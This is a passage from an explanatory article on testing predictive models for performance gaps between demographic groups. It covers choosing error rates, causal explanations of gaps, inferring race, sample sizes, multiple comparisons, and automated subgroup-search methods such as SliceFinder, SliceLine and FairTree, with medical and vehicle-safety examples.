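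Researchers disagree about which measure to give up. Hardt and colleagues defend equal error rates partly because requiring them gives the decision-maker a reason to collect better information about a group for which the model makes many errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that a high false positive rate need not come from poor information. They built a model of violent reoffending from the Broward County data. In pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the model rated the reoffender as riskier 76 percent of the time among Black defendants and 75 percent among white defendants, yet its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants.

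Corbett-Davies and Goel also imagine prosecutors bringing many more low-risk Black defendants to court for minor drug offences. If judges release all of these defendants before trial, the number of Black defendants who don't reoffend grows while the number wrongly detained stays the same. The false positive rate for Black defendants therefore falls, although no one is better off. Corbett-Davies and Goel would usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone, even though error rates will then differ between groups.

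### Choosing by the cost of each error

A single threshold still has to come from somewhere. Flagging a person with risk *r* is worthwhile if the expected cost of a miss, *r* times the cost of a miss, is at least as large as the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − *r*) times the cost of a false alarm. If correct decisions carry no extra costs or benefits, the best threshold is

τ = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

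If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, τ is 10 percent. The relative harm of the two errors also helps testers decide which error rates to compare. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, also base this choice on the intended clinical use, and focus on calibration in their own work.

For a cancer screen, testers should compare miss rates first, because an undetected tumour can kill, while a false alarm usually leads to more tests. Those tests can also cause harm. Matos and colleagues note that doctors may refer men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, for a biopsy, and that only a small proportion of these men turn out to have high-grade cancer. Testers should therefore also check calibration around the risk level at which doctors order a biopsy.

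Net benefit combines the two errors according to their costs:

net benefit = TPR · *p* − FPR · (1 − *p*) · *w*, where *w* = τ/(1 − τ)

With a threshold of 10 percent, *w* is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel one hit. In the table with base rates of 10 and 30 percent, group A gets 90 − 60/9, or about 83 net hits per 1,000 people, and group B gets 270 − 180/9, or 250. Group B benefits more from screening despite its much higher false positive rate, because it has more disease to find. But if doctors sent everyone for further tests, group A would get no net hits and group B would get 222. Compared with testing everyone, the model adds 83 net hits in group A and only 28 in group B. Which group benefits more from the model therefore depends on what the hospital would do without it.

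Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, proposed comparing groups by net benefit. According to Matos and colleagues, the study used records of 477,558 people in Britain to predict type 2 diabetes and found that including ethnicity as a predictor increased the net benefit for Asian and Black people. Of the 63 measures in the review, subgroup net benefit was the only one designed to capture clinical usefulness. Matos and colleagues recommend it where there is a clear clinical reason for the threshold, though they want more evidence on how it behaves.

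With an automatic emergency brake, either error can injure someone. The car may hit a pedestrian it failed to detect, or it may brake hard for nothing and be struck from behind. The American rule, the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), therefore requires cars to avoid hitting test devices that stand in for vehicles and pedestrians, and adds two tests for false activation. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, but in November 2026 the government proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, as Perez reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026).

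Equalized odds is a poor fit for automatic braking because it requires a false positive rate for each group. Calculating that rate means counting the occasions when the car was right not to brake, and there is no obvious way to count them on an ordinary drive. Many false activations also happen with no pedestrian nearby, so they can't be assigned to any group of pedestrians. It makes more sense to limit the miss rate for the worst-served group of pedestrians and to set a separate limit on false activations per kilometre.

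When police search a database for a suspect's face, testers should first compare false positive rates, at the threshold the police actually use, because almost everyone in the database is innocent. Suppose the database holds 500,000 people from each of two groups, and the program wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 people from group A and 5 in 100,000 from group B. One search then produces about 5 false matches from group A and 25 from group B, and equal miss rates would not prevent them. Detectives also need the predictive value, which is the share of matches that are correct. In this example, even if the program also finds the real suspect, only about 1 match in 31 is correct, so a match alone is weak evidence.

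### Gaps that the best possible model would have

Testers can pick the right error rate and still misread a difference between groups. Pfohl and colleagues question whether equal performance is a sign of fairness, even when the sample is huge and representative and the labels are correct, because a model's average performance depends on the mix of cases it receives. The best possible predictions did not guarantee equal performance in any of the situations they analysed. A model with equal error rates might even perform worse than it could for one of the groups.

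To work out what a gap means, they draw causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram for what they call covariate shift might look like this in a hospital:

group ↔ blood test reading → disease

The double arrow means that something outside the diagram, such as poverty, makes readings differ between the groups. The single arrow means that the disease depends on the reading in the same way in every group. Suppose that 50 percent of people with a high reading and 10 percent of people with a low reading have the disease. The best model that uses only the reading gives a score of 0.5 to people with a high reading and 0.1 to people with a low one. With a threshold of 0.3, it flags everyone with a high reading.

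| | Group A (1,000) | Group B (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| High readings | 200 | 600 |
| Low readings | 800 | 400 |
| Hits | 100 | 300 |
| Misses | 80 | 40 |
| Miss rate | 44% | 12% |
| False positive rate | 12% | 45% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups and treats any two people with the same reading alike. Adding each patient's group as an input would not improve it. Yet it misses 44 percent of the sick people in group A and 12 percent in group B, because more of group A's sick people have low readings. The gap is even larger in the researchers' own simulation of this diagram, where the reading averages −2 in one group and 0 in the other. With their settings and a threshold of 0.5, the best possible model would miss about 96 percent of cases in the first group and 40 percent in the second.

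Pfohl and colleagues recommend a controlled comparison alongside the ordinary one. Testers reweight the whole population to match group A's mix of readings, 20 percent high and 80 percent low, and then recalculate the miss rate. In this example it comes to 44 percent, the same as group A's rate, so the difference in readings accounts for the whole gap. If group A's actual rate were 55 percent, something else would be contributing, such as a form of the disease that the blood test detects less well in that group.

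The controlled comparison has a serious weakness, which the researchers acknowledge: it cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one that uses the same information. A model that wrongly flagged low readings and cleared high ones would also show no difference after reweighting.

Explaining a gap also does not make it safe. In the example, 80 sick people in group A go home without a diagnosis, whatever the statistical reason. The hospital needs the ordinary miss rate to judge whether that risk is tolerable. If the rate is too high, the hospital may need a second blood test rather than a better model.

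The same gap can mean something different under another diagram. If a disease is equally common in two groups but looks different in them, as heart attacks can in the very old, a model that ignores group membership will generally give miscalibrated scores, and adding group membership as an input should help. If the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, a model that ignores group membership will have the same miss rate and false positive rate in both groups. A clear gap in either rate would then be evidence that the diagram is wrong.

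Real data do not come with a diagram of their causes. When Pfohl and colleagues applied their method to American census records, matching people on recorded traits such as age and education explained more of the racial differences in a model that predicted income than in one that predicted public health insurance. They treat such results as a test of assumptions about the causes, which people who know the subject should propose first.

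Selection bias can invalidate both kinds of comparison. It arises when the people in the data differ systematically from the people on whom the hospital will use the model. If entry into the data depends only on the reading, a well-fitted model can still give everyone correct scores. Scores become unreliable when entry depends on whether people are sick, and the problem is worse when that dependence differs between groups.

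In one of the researchers' simulations, the data include 80 percent of the healthy people in both groups, but only 50 percent of the sick people in one group and 25 percent in the other. If each group has 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, all with a true risk of 50 percent, the data include 50 sick and 80 healthy patients from the first group, for an apparent risk of 38 percent. They include 25 sick and 80 healthy patients from the second, for an apparent risk of 24 percent. A model trained on these data would underestimate the risk in both groups, and more so in the second. With a threshold of 30 percent, it would flag the patients in the first group but not those in the second, who would be sent home.

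A test on the same data would show perfectly calibrated scores in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues therefore want testers to state how people came to be in the data and which causal assumptions the comparison relies on. Reweighting can reveal this bias only if testers know how the selection worked. A hospital that mostly diagnoses the patients its model flags may have to examine a random sample of the others to find out.

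## Planning a bias test

Testers have to choose an error rate, decide which groups to compare, find out who belongs to them and collect enough cases. They should make these choices before they see any results, because afterwards they can usually find a defensible choice that lets the model pass.

### The use and the harmful error

A plan begins with how people will use the model's output. *KAISEN* recommends writing down who reads the score, when they get it, how they respond, and what harm misses and false alarms cause. For a sepsis alarm, where delay can kill, the paper compares miss rates at a fixed alarm rate, so that a model can't pass by flagging everyone.

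A bias test of a model that predicts death in intensive care needs to compare false alarms as well as misses between patient groups. A false alarm may lead doctors to discuss the goals of care too early with the family of a patient who would have survived.

### Which groups to compare

The first groups to test come from the hazard analysis. For the triage tool, these included patients over 80 and patients who speak little English. Known biological differences add others, such as newborns, whose normal vital signs differ from those of the adults in most sepsis training data. Equipment can define a group too. According to *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, the sensitivity of one lung-nodule detector approved in Japan ranged from 65 percent on GE scanners to 69 percent on Canon ones. If poorer districts have different scanners, the detector's sensitivity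 could differ between patients in poorer and richer districts.

A model can also work acceptably for women, for Black patients and for older patients, yet fail older Black women. Such combined groups are hard to test because each added characteristic leaves fewer people. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used records of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80 and only 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race had fewer than 25 people.

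Each group added to a bias test needs more data, so the list of groups should be short and give a reason for including each one. Finding groups that nobody thought to list requires a separate search.

### Finding out who belongs to each group

For traits such as race, the best source is the person's own answer. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) calls self-report the gold standard, but notes that health records often lack it and that the missing answers are often not random. Dropping those patients can distort the test. In the German triage data, the model missed a third of the most urgent patients with no recorded age, so "not recorded" is worth testing as a separate group.

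Asking people about their race or disability raises privacy concerns. A hospital that records the answers for a bias test creates a file that could leak or be used for another purpose, and patients may reasonably refuse to answer. The law may also forbid the question. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains that American lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages. A separate body could hold the answers and give testers only group totals, although totals for a very small group can still identify someone.

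To test whether a car detects dark-skinned pedestrians, testers need annotators to judge skin tone from photographs or video, because they may be unable to ask the people shown. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, had five photographers in India and five in the United States rate skin tone on a ten-point scale. For some of the same pictures, the photographers in India tended to choose points 3 to 5 and those in the United States points 5 to 7. Only three images showed a significant difference, but a larger experiment with trained annotators in five regions also found regional differences. Barrett (2023), in *Skin Deep*, found that agreement also depended on the order of the scale and on whether the picture showed a face. Schumann and colleagues advise recruiting annotators from varied backgrounds and collecting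 several ratings for each image.

When records contain names and addresses but not race, American testers often infer it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG):

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are White, and a Black person is six times as likely as a White person to live in a certain neighbourhood. Multiplying each share by its relative likelihood gives 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so someone with that surname who lives there has a 2.4/3, or 80 percent, chance of being Black.

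Xin and colleagues checked a version that also uses first names against the race that 1.85 million North Carolina voters had reported. It labelled as White 140,072 of the 433,825 voters who said they were Black, nearly a third.

Mistakes in group labels mix the groups together, which tends to shrink a measured gap. For example, a model might miss 20 percent of cases among Black patients and 10 percent among White patients. If a quarter of the patients labelled Black are White and a tenth of those labelled White are Black, the measured rates are 17.5 and 11 percent, so the gap appears to be 6.5 percentage points instead of 10.

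Using inferred race can also make the measured gap larger. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car-insurance premiums for their age, sex and postal area. By self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters. If errors in inferring race had only mixed the groups, the gap would have shrunk to $1.71, but it grew to $3.42. This happened because the method relies partly on address, so its errors varied with the racial make-up of the area, as did premiums.

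Testers lose less information if they keep the race probabilities instead of assigning everyone to one category, as *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) and Wastvedt and colleagues recommend. A missed patient with an 80 percent chance of being Black then counts as 0.8 of a miss among Black patients. But *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the estimated disparity is still biased, even with more data, if the outcome depends on race among people with the same surname, address and other recorded traits.

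The method is also much less accurate for some groups than for others. Given one person who is American Indian or Alaska Native and one who is not, BISG assigns the first a higher probability of belonging to that group only 61 percent of the time, compared with 93 to 95 percent in the same test for the four largest US racial and ethnic groups. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) notes that BISG reportedly works less well for younger people. Wastvedt and colleagues suggest recalculating the error rates under a range of assumed labelling mistakes to see whether the gap remains. Inferring race also raises the privacy objection, since the tester assigns people a race without asking them.

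### Setting the pass mark

A safety-critical test needs a maximum miss rate for every group, and it may also need a maximum gap between groups. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) suggests considering the gap under existing practice, such as ordinary medical care, when deciding how large a gap to tolerate. If a law sets the limit, the plan has to use it.

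A common alternative is to pass any model that shows no statistically significant gap between groups. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains that this is a poor rule because it fails models over trivial gaps when the data set is huge. It also passes models with serious gaps when the data set is small, so a developer could pass by testing fewer people. The paper recommends equivalence testing, in which a model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the tolerance.

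A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For a difference between two miss rates, *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub>, an approximate 95 percent interval is

(*m*<sub>B</sub> − *m*<sub>A</sub>) ± 1.96 · √[*m*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>A</sub>)/*n*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>B</sub>)/*n*<sub>B</sub>]

where *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of real cases. Suppose a model misses 20 of 400 cases in group A and 12 of 120 in group B. The measured gap is 5 percentage points, and the interval runs from −0.8 to 10.8. If the hospital tolerates a gap of 2 points, the model has not passed, because the true gap could be 10 points. The test has not proved a violation either, because the true gap could be zero. The honest verdict is "unresolved".

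How to treat an unresolved result depends on the purpose of the test. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying a violation from screening for one. An auditor who certifies a violation needs strong protection against wrongly flagging an acceptable model, so the entire interval for the estimated disparity should lie above the tolerance. Screening accepts more false warnings in order to miss fewer real violations. Before a safety-critical model goes into use, the developer should have to show that it is within the limits. An unresolved result should not count as a pass, because the groups with the least data would then get the weakest protection.

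### Collecting enough cases

Small tests can show large gaps between groups by chance. In a teaching example from Google, a model misses 1 of 11 tumours in women and 5 of 11 in men, differences Google calls "stark". If the model were equally good for both sexes, a gap at least this large would occur about 15 percent of the time.

A small test that finds no errors is no more reliable. Suppose the triage tool and the nurse together catch all 60 seriously ill patients over 80. If their true miss rate were 5 percent, they would have a 4.6 percent chance of catching all 60 (0.95<sup>60</sup>), so the test can't rule out a rate of about 5 percent. To support the 1 percent limit in the earlier example, testers would need about 300 such patients with no misses, or about 470 with one.

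Comparing two groups takes more. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For equal groups, a formula in Singh and colleagues' tutorial reduces to

real cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*m*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>A</sub>) + *m*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>B</sub>)] / (*m*<sub>B</sub> − *m*<sub>A</sub>)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives 80 percent power.

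| Miss rates to tell apart | Real cases per group | People per group if 10% have the condition | People per group if 2% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 140 | 1,400 | 6,900 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 4,300 | 21,600 |
| 5% and 7.5% | 1,470 | 14,700 | 73,400 |

These figures are for detecting a gap of any size. To show that a true gap of 5 points exceeds a tolerance of 2, testers must detect a difference of only 3 points, so they need about 1,200 cases instead of 430.

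The size of the smaller group usually limits what a test can detect. With 100 real cases in group B and 1,000 in group A, a test has a 37 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 5 percent. Ten times as many cases from group A would raise this chance only to 38 percent. Testers should therefore sample the smaller group more heavily. If group B supplies a tenth of the real cases, as it might in a simple random sample, the test needs about 2,990 real cases in total for an 80 percent chance of detecting the same difference. With an even split, it needs about 860.

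Singh and colleagues advise running a small pilot study if nobody can reasonably estimate the error rates. They also stress that the sample has to represent the people the model will be used on. For a hospital, that means its own mix of patients, scanners and ways of recording a diagnosis. If testers can only get data from elsewhere, their conclusions apply to the population the data came from.

Collecting 430 known cases per group is much cheaper than following 21,600 people, and it is enough to calculate a miss rate. But known cases exclude undiagnosed patients, so this shortcut can make the model look better than it is.

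### Fixing the analysis

The same model can get very different results depending on how testers score it. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) scored one model in 28 ways by varying a few ordinary evaluation decisions, such as how to group people, and found that these choices alone could substantially change its equalized odds difference. Choosing among them after seeing the results is called "fairness hacking", and *Fairness Hacking* (2023) shows that it can succeed by exploiting statistical noise alone. The plan should therefore set the threshold, error rate, group boundaries, exclusions and treatment of missing data in advance.

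The test plan should also limit the number of comparisons. If a model has no real gaps between groups and testers make 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 percent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 needs a *p*-value of 0.0025 or less. (A *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if there were no real difference.) This keeps the risk of any false alarm at or below 5 percent, but makes real gaps harder to detect. Telling a rate of 5 percent from a rate of 10 percent now takes about 820 cases per group instead of 430.

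The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps testers report. Testers rank the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on. They find the last *p*-value that is within its limit, then report that gap and all those ranked before it. If the five smallest values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.04 and the rest are above 0.05, this procedure reports four gaps and Bonferroni reports one.

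In a safety test, missing a real gap between groups may do more harm than reporting one that isn't there. A sensible compromise is to choose a few main comparisons in advance, correct for multiple comparisons among them, and treat any other finding as tentative until it has been checked on new data.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) is a compact example of a full analysis. The researchers compared each subgroup with everyone outside it, at a fixed threshold of 0.5, and applied a Bonferroni correction. They used Wilson intervals for the rates within each subgroup because these suit small samples better than the simple formula. If a model missed none of 60 cases, the simple formula would give an interval of zero width.

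### Groups that are too small

Some groups will be too small for reliable estimates, however the test is planned. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) calculates error rates only for groups with at least 30 real cases and 30 non-cases. A minimum like this prevents absurd results but does not make the estimates precise. For example, three misses in 30 cases are compatible with a true miss rate between about 3 and 26 percent.

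Testers often merge small groups into a category called "other". *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) warns that this can hide differences in error rates. For example, merging two equally large groups with miss rates of 2 and 18 percent produces one group with an unremarkable miss rate of 10 percent.

Partial pooling keeps the groups separate but lets each borrow information from related ones:

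estimate = *w* · (the group's own rate) + (1 − *w*) · (the rate expected from related groups)

The weight *w* on a group's own data approaches 1 as those data grow. Suppose a model misses 2 of 8 cases among older Black women, or 25 percent, while its results for older people, Black people and women suggest a miss rate of 12 percent. If true rates typically differ from such predictions by about 5 percentage points, *w* is 0.16 and the estimate is 14 percent. With 200 misses in 800 cases, *w* would be 0.95 and the estimate 24 percent.

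Herlihy and colleagues used a more elaborate version, a regression with terms for each trait and each combination of traits, and found it considerably more accurate than separate estimates, especially for small groups. *SureMap* (2024) extends the idea to several organisations that test the same model, so a hospital with eight older Black women in its data could also draw on summary figures from other hospitals. However, a pooled estimate can hide a problem that affects only one combination of traits. If the true miss rate for older Black women is 25 percent, a pooled estimate of 14 percent is falsely reassuring. Pooling is therefore useful for deciding where to collect more data, but it isn't enough to show that a model is safe for a small group.

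*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows that the same gap is much harder to confirm in a small group. The researchers planted it in subgroups of different sizes, and their method confirmed it in about 9 percent of runs with 5 members and 95 percent with 120. They recommend labeling a group "unresolved" when the method doesn't confirm a gap. If they suspect harm in a group too small to test, they look for other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how the group's trait could affect the outcome. A hospital can also add a safeguard for that group without waiting for proof.

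### Recording the plan and the test

Testers should date the plan and store it where they can't quietly edit it, so that any later change needs an explanation. The record should include the number of real cases in each group and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. *KAISEN* points out that the printed output of a clean result looks the same whether there is no disparity, the test examined the wrong features, or the group was too small.

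The record should also list the software and its numerical settings. *Same Model, Different People* reran audits with different settings, such as how precisely the computer stores numbers. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts that sampling error already left uncertain changed, but none of the 43 clearer verdicts did.

### How often subgroup results reach the public

Most published tests of medical models contain no subgroup results. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 studies (14 percent) gave both the number of patients and the model's performance by sex, age or race, and only 8 did so for race.

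Without such results, a good average guarantees little. Walston and colleagues calculate the lowest sensitivity (the share of real cases found) that a subgroup could have:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / subgroup's share of the cases

One chest X-ray product averaged 84 percent sensitivity, and women made up about 47 percent of its test patients. If women also made up about 47 percent of the cases, the product's sensitivity for them could have been as low as 66 percent. For a group with 14 percent of the cases, it could have been zero. These are the lowest figures the average allows, and the real ones are probably much better, but readers of the studies cannot check.

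Many of the data sets are also too small for anyone to do the comparison later. For a tuberculosis detector with a sensitivity near 90 percent, Walston and colleagues estimate that a study needs at least 139 infected people of each sex, which means about 1,400 people of each sex if a tenth have the disease. Fourteen of the 21 tuberculosis data sets they examined were probably too small.

Public summaries of medical devices cleared by the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rarely report performance by subgroup. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries for 691 devices cleared by July 2023. Sixty of them (8.7 percent) reported subgroup performance, including 49 by sex, 37 by age and 17 by race or ethnicity. Manufacturers may have run other tests that they did not publish. Where the summaries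 gave a sample size, the median was 300. If a tenth of those 300 people had the disease, and half of that tenth were women, the test would include about 15 women with the disease.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 15.5 percent of the summaries for the 168 devices the FDA authorised in 2024 mentioned the race or ethnicity of the people tested. The Japanese review found no radiology product with results broken down by age, sex or ethnicity.

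Research models are seldom tested for bias either. Only 8 of the 121 studies reviewed in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* reported performance by subgroup or tried to reduce bias. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, which reviews models for fighting antibiotic-resistant infections, found that 16.2 percent of studies compared subgroups and the same share justified their sample size. Only 7.5 percent were registered and 1.2 percent had a protocol, so readers could seldom check whether the researchers had chosen their analysis in advance.

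The evidence is mixed on whether reporting is improving. Lin and colleagues found subgroup results for 2.5 percent of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3 percent of those cleared since. Walston and colleagues found no significant rise in reporting among published radiology studies, but their confidence interval runs from a 4 percent yearly fall in the odds of reporting to a 13 percent yearly rise, so the trend in those studies is unresolved.

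## Finding subgroups nobody listed

Reporting results by sex, age and race would still leave some dangerous failures hidden, because the people affected share a trait that nobody thought to list. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Given one X-ray with a collapsed lung and one without, it scored the right one higher 87 percent of the time. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The figure was 94 percent for collapsed lungs with a drain and 77 percent for those without. Since 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already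 treated, and hid the model's weaker performance on untreated collapsed lungs, which can kill.

Testers can also check every group on their list and overlook a combination of groups with a higher error rate. Suppose a model misses 5 percent of cases among younger women and older men, and 15 percent among older women and younger men. If each of the four groups has the same number of cases, the miss rate is 10 percent for women, men, younger people and older people. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, proved that finding such hidden disparities is computationally hard in the worst case, though they expected ordinary learning methods to find many of them in practice.

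Checking every combination of traits becomes impossible as the number of traits grows. Ten yes-or-no traits divide people into 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, cells. Telling a miss rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent takes 430 real cases per cell, so a full test would need about 440,000 real cases, even if they were spread evenly. Including broader subgroups that leave some traits open, such as "women with diabetes" of any age, brings the total to 59,048 subgroups. With 30 traits there are about 206 trillion, too many for a computer to check one by one.

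### Searching the combinations

Computer scientists call a subgroup defined by recorded values a slice. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe SliceFinder, a program that starts with broad slices and narrows them:

1. It gives each test case a loss, a penalty that grows as the model's score moves away from the truth, and cuts numerical traits such as age into ranges.
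2. It takes every slice with one condition, such as "over 80", and compares the average loss there with the average for everyone else.
3. It reports the slice if the difference is both large and statistically significant.
4. It adds a condition to each slice that did not qualify, such as "admitted at night and diabetic", and repeats the comparison until it has found as many slices as the user asked for.

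"Large" refers to the effect size, the difference in average loss divided by a typical spread of the losses. The researchers mostly required at least 0.4. SliceFinder allows for multiple comparisons with an error budget that shrinks with each failed test and grows with each discovery.

SliceFinder does not subdivide a slice it has already reported. Flagging "over 80" could therefore hide a much worse slice inside it, such as "over 80 with dementia". Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object to this rule and rank all slices by a score instead:

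score = α · (slice's average error / overall average error − 1) − (1 − α) · (*n* / slice size − 1)

Here *n* is the number of people tested, and α sets how much error counts relative to size. Adding a condition never increases a slice's size or total error, so SliceLine can calculate the highest score any narrower slice could reach. It skips narrower slices that cannot rank among the top slices, and still finds the true top slices. On census records of 32,561 people with 14 traits, it never took more than 68 seconds. On data sets with strongly correlated traits, the researchers had to limit slices to three or four conditions.

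The score favours large slices. With α at 0.95, the value used in most of the researchers' experiments, a slice with 10 percent of the people needs about 1.5 times the average error to score above zero, and one with 1 percent needs more than six times. This suits a developer who wants to raise average accuracy, but a hospital using the score could overlook a small group in serious danger.

Both programs can also flag a group merely because its outcomes are hard to predict. Even with perfect risk estimates, the average log loss (SliceFinder's usual penalty) is about 0.20 in a group where everyone's risk is 5 percent and 0.69 where everyone's risk is 45 percent. Testers need to check whether a better model could reduce the difference.

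A thorough search can also produce more slices than anyone can review. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, tested a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays. SliceFinder searched 34,716 slices with up to two conditions and flagged 748, many of them overlapping. The researchers' method, AFISP, first finds the tenth of the data on which the model does worst, then looks for simple rules that describe it. It returned 13 subgroups. In the worst subgroup, patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, the model ranked a patient who deteriorated above one who did not 81 percent of the time, compared with 98.6 percent overall. AFISP may miss more subgroups than SliceFinder. When the researchers planted one bad subgroup in simulated data, SliceFinder found it in 95 percent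 of runs and AFISP in 83 percent, although with only 50 runs that difference could be chance.

### Trees that split where the errors change

With SliceFinder and SliceLine, someone must divide age into ranges, and badly chosen ranges can obscure the problem. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids this by adapting tests from psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities, and applying them to a model's errors. Psychometricians have long used such tests to check whether an exam question is harder for one group than for equally able people in another.

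To test age, FairTree subtracts each person's actual outcome from the prediction, lines people up from youngest to oldest, and keeps a running total of how far each error is from the average error:

*W*(*k*) = [(*R*<sub>1</sub> − *R̄*) + … + (*R<sub>k</sub>* − *R̄*)] / (σ√*n*)

*R*<sub>1</sub> is the youngest person's error, *R̄* is the average error, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If the model is equally accurate at every age, the total fluctuates near zero and has a 5 percent chance of ever going above 1.358 or below −1.358.

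Suppose a model is right on average for the youngest 300 of 400 patients but underestimates the risk for the oldest 100 by 15 percentage points. The average error is −0.0375. Going from youngest to oldest, the running total of each error minus that average climbs by about 0.0375 per patient and reaches 11.25 at the 300th. If σ is 0.4, dividing by 0.4 × √400 gives 1.41, just past the limit. FairTree splits the patients at that point and tests each part again, for every trait, until it finds no further significant change.

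This first test looks for bias, meaning errors that tend in one direction. FairTree then repeats the procedure on the squared errors to look for variance, meaning predictions that are right on average but erratic. Debelak suggests that bias may call for a change in how the model learns, while variance often calls for more or better data from the group. The variance test needs care with yes-or-no outcomes, because squared errors are naturally larger where the risk is near 50 percent.

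The unfairness tree of Neher and Wolfson compares two shares. For a model that predicts deaths, it asks what share of the predicted deaths, and what share of the actual deaths, occurred among patients up to a given age. If the model's relative error is the same at all ages, the shares match everywhere. The procedure at each branch has two steps:

1. It finds the largest gap between the two shares for every trait, shuffles the patients 500 times to see how large a gap chance would produce, and picks the trait with the smallest *p*-value, provided that it is significant.
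2. It splits the patients at the value of that trait where the gap is largest.

The tree tests for differences in the true positive rate by comparing the flagged real cases with all real cases. For precision, or predictive value, it compares the flagged real cases with everyone flagged. The calibration version compares shares, so it cannot detect an error that affects everyone equally. For example, a model that predicted half the true number of deaths in every group would produce no splits.

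Treatment can distort the comparison too. If doctors save many of the patients the model rates as high-risk, the model appears to have overestimated their risk. Neher and Wolfson therefore estimate what would have happened under a reference treatment. This works only if the records include everything that influenced the doctors' choices.

### One tree, from the first split to a flagged leaf

In an invented example, a model predicts 1,000 deaths among 10,000 heart attack patients, and 1,000 die. An unfairness tree can split the patients by age, sex and delay before treatment.

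Patients treated within four hours account for 50 percent of the predicted deaths but 44 percent of the actual ones, a gap of 6 points. The largest gap is 2 points for age and 1 point for sex. Treatment delay has the smallest *p*-value, so the tree splits on it first.

Among the patients treated later, those under 75 account for 60 percent of the predicted deaths and 55 percent of the actual ones. This gap is also significant, so the tree splits again at 75. Among the patients treated early, no gap is larger than chance would explain, so that branch ends. The end of each branch is called a leaf.

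| Leaf | Patients | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated within four hours | 6,000 | 500 | 440 | 12% fewer |
| Treated later, under 75 | 3,000 | 300 | 310 | 3% more |
| Treated later, 75 or over | 1,000 | 200 | 250 | 25% more |

The tester flags the last leaf. An average patient there has a score of 20 percent but a true risk of 25 percent, so a hospital that closely monitors everyone above 22 percent would not monitor that patient closely. A comparison by age alone would have shown little, because patients aged 75 or over had only 5 percent more deaths than predicted when early and late treatment were combined.

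Both kinds of tree can miss a combination like the one among older women and younger men, because they test one trait at a time. If neither age nor sex shows a gap alone, the tree never makes the first split. SliceFinder's step-by-step search, however, goes on to test pairs of traits.

### How many people the trees need

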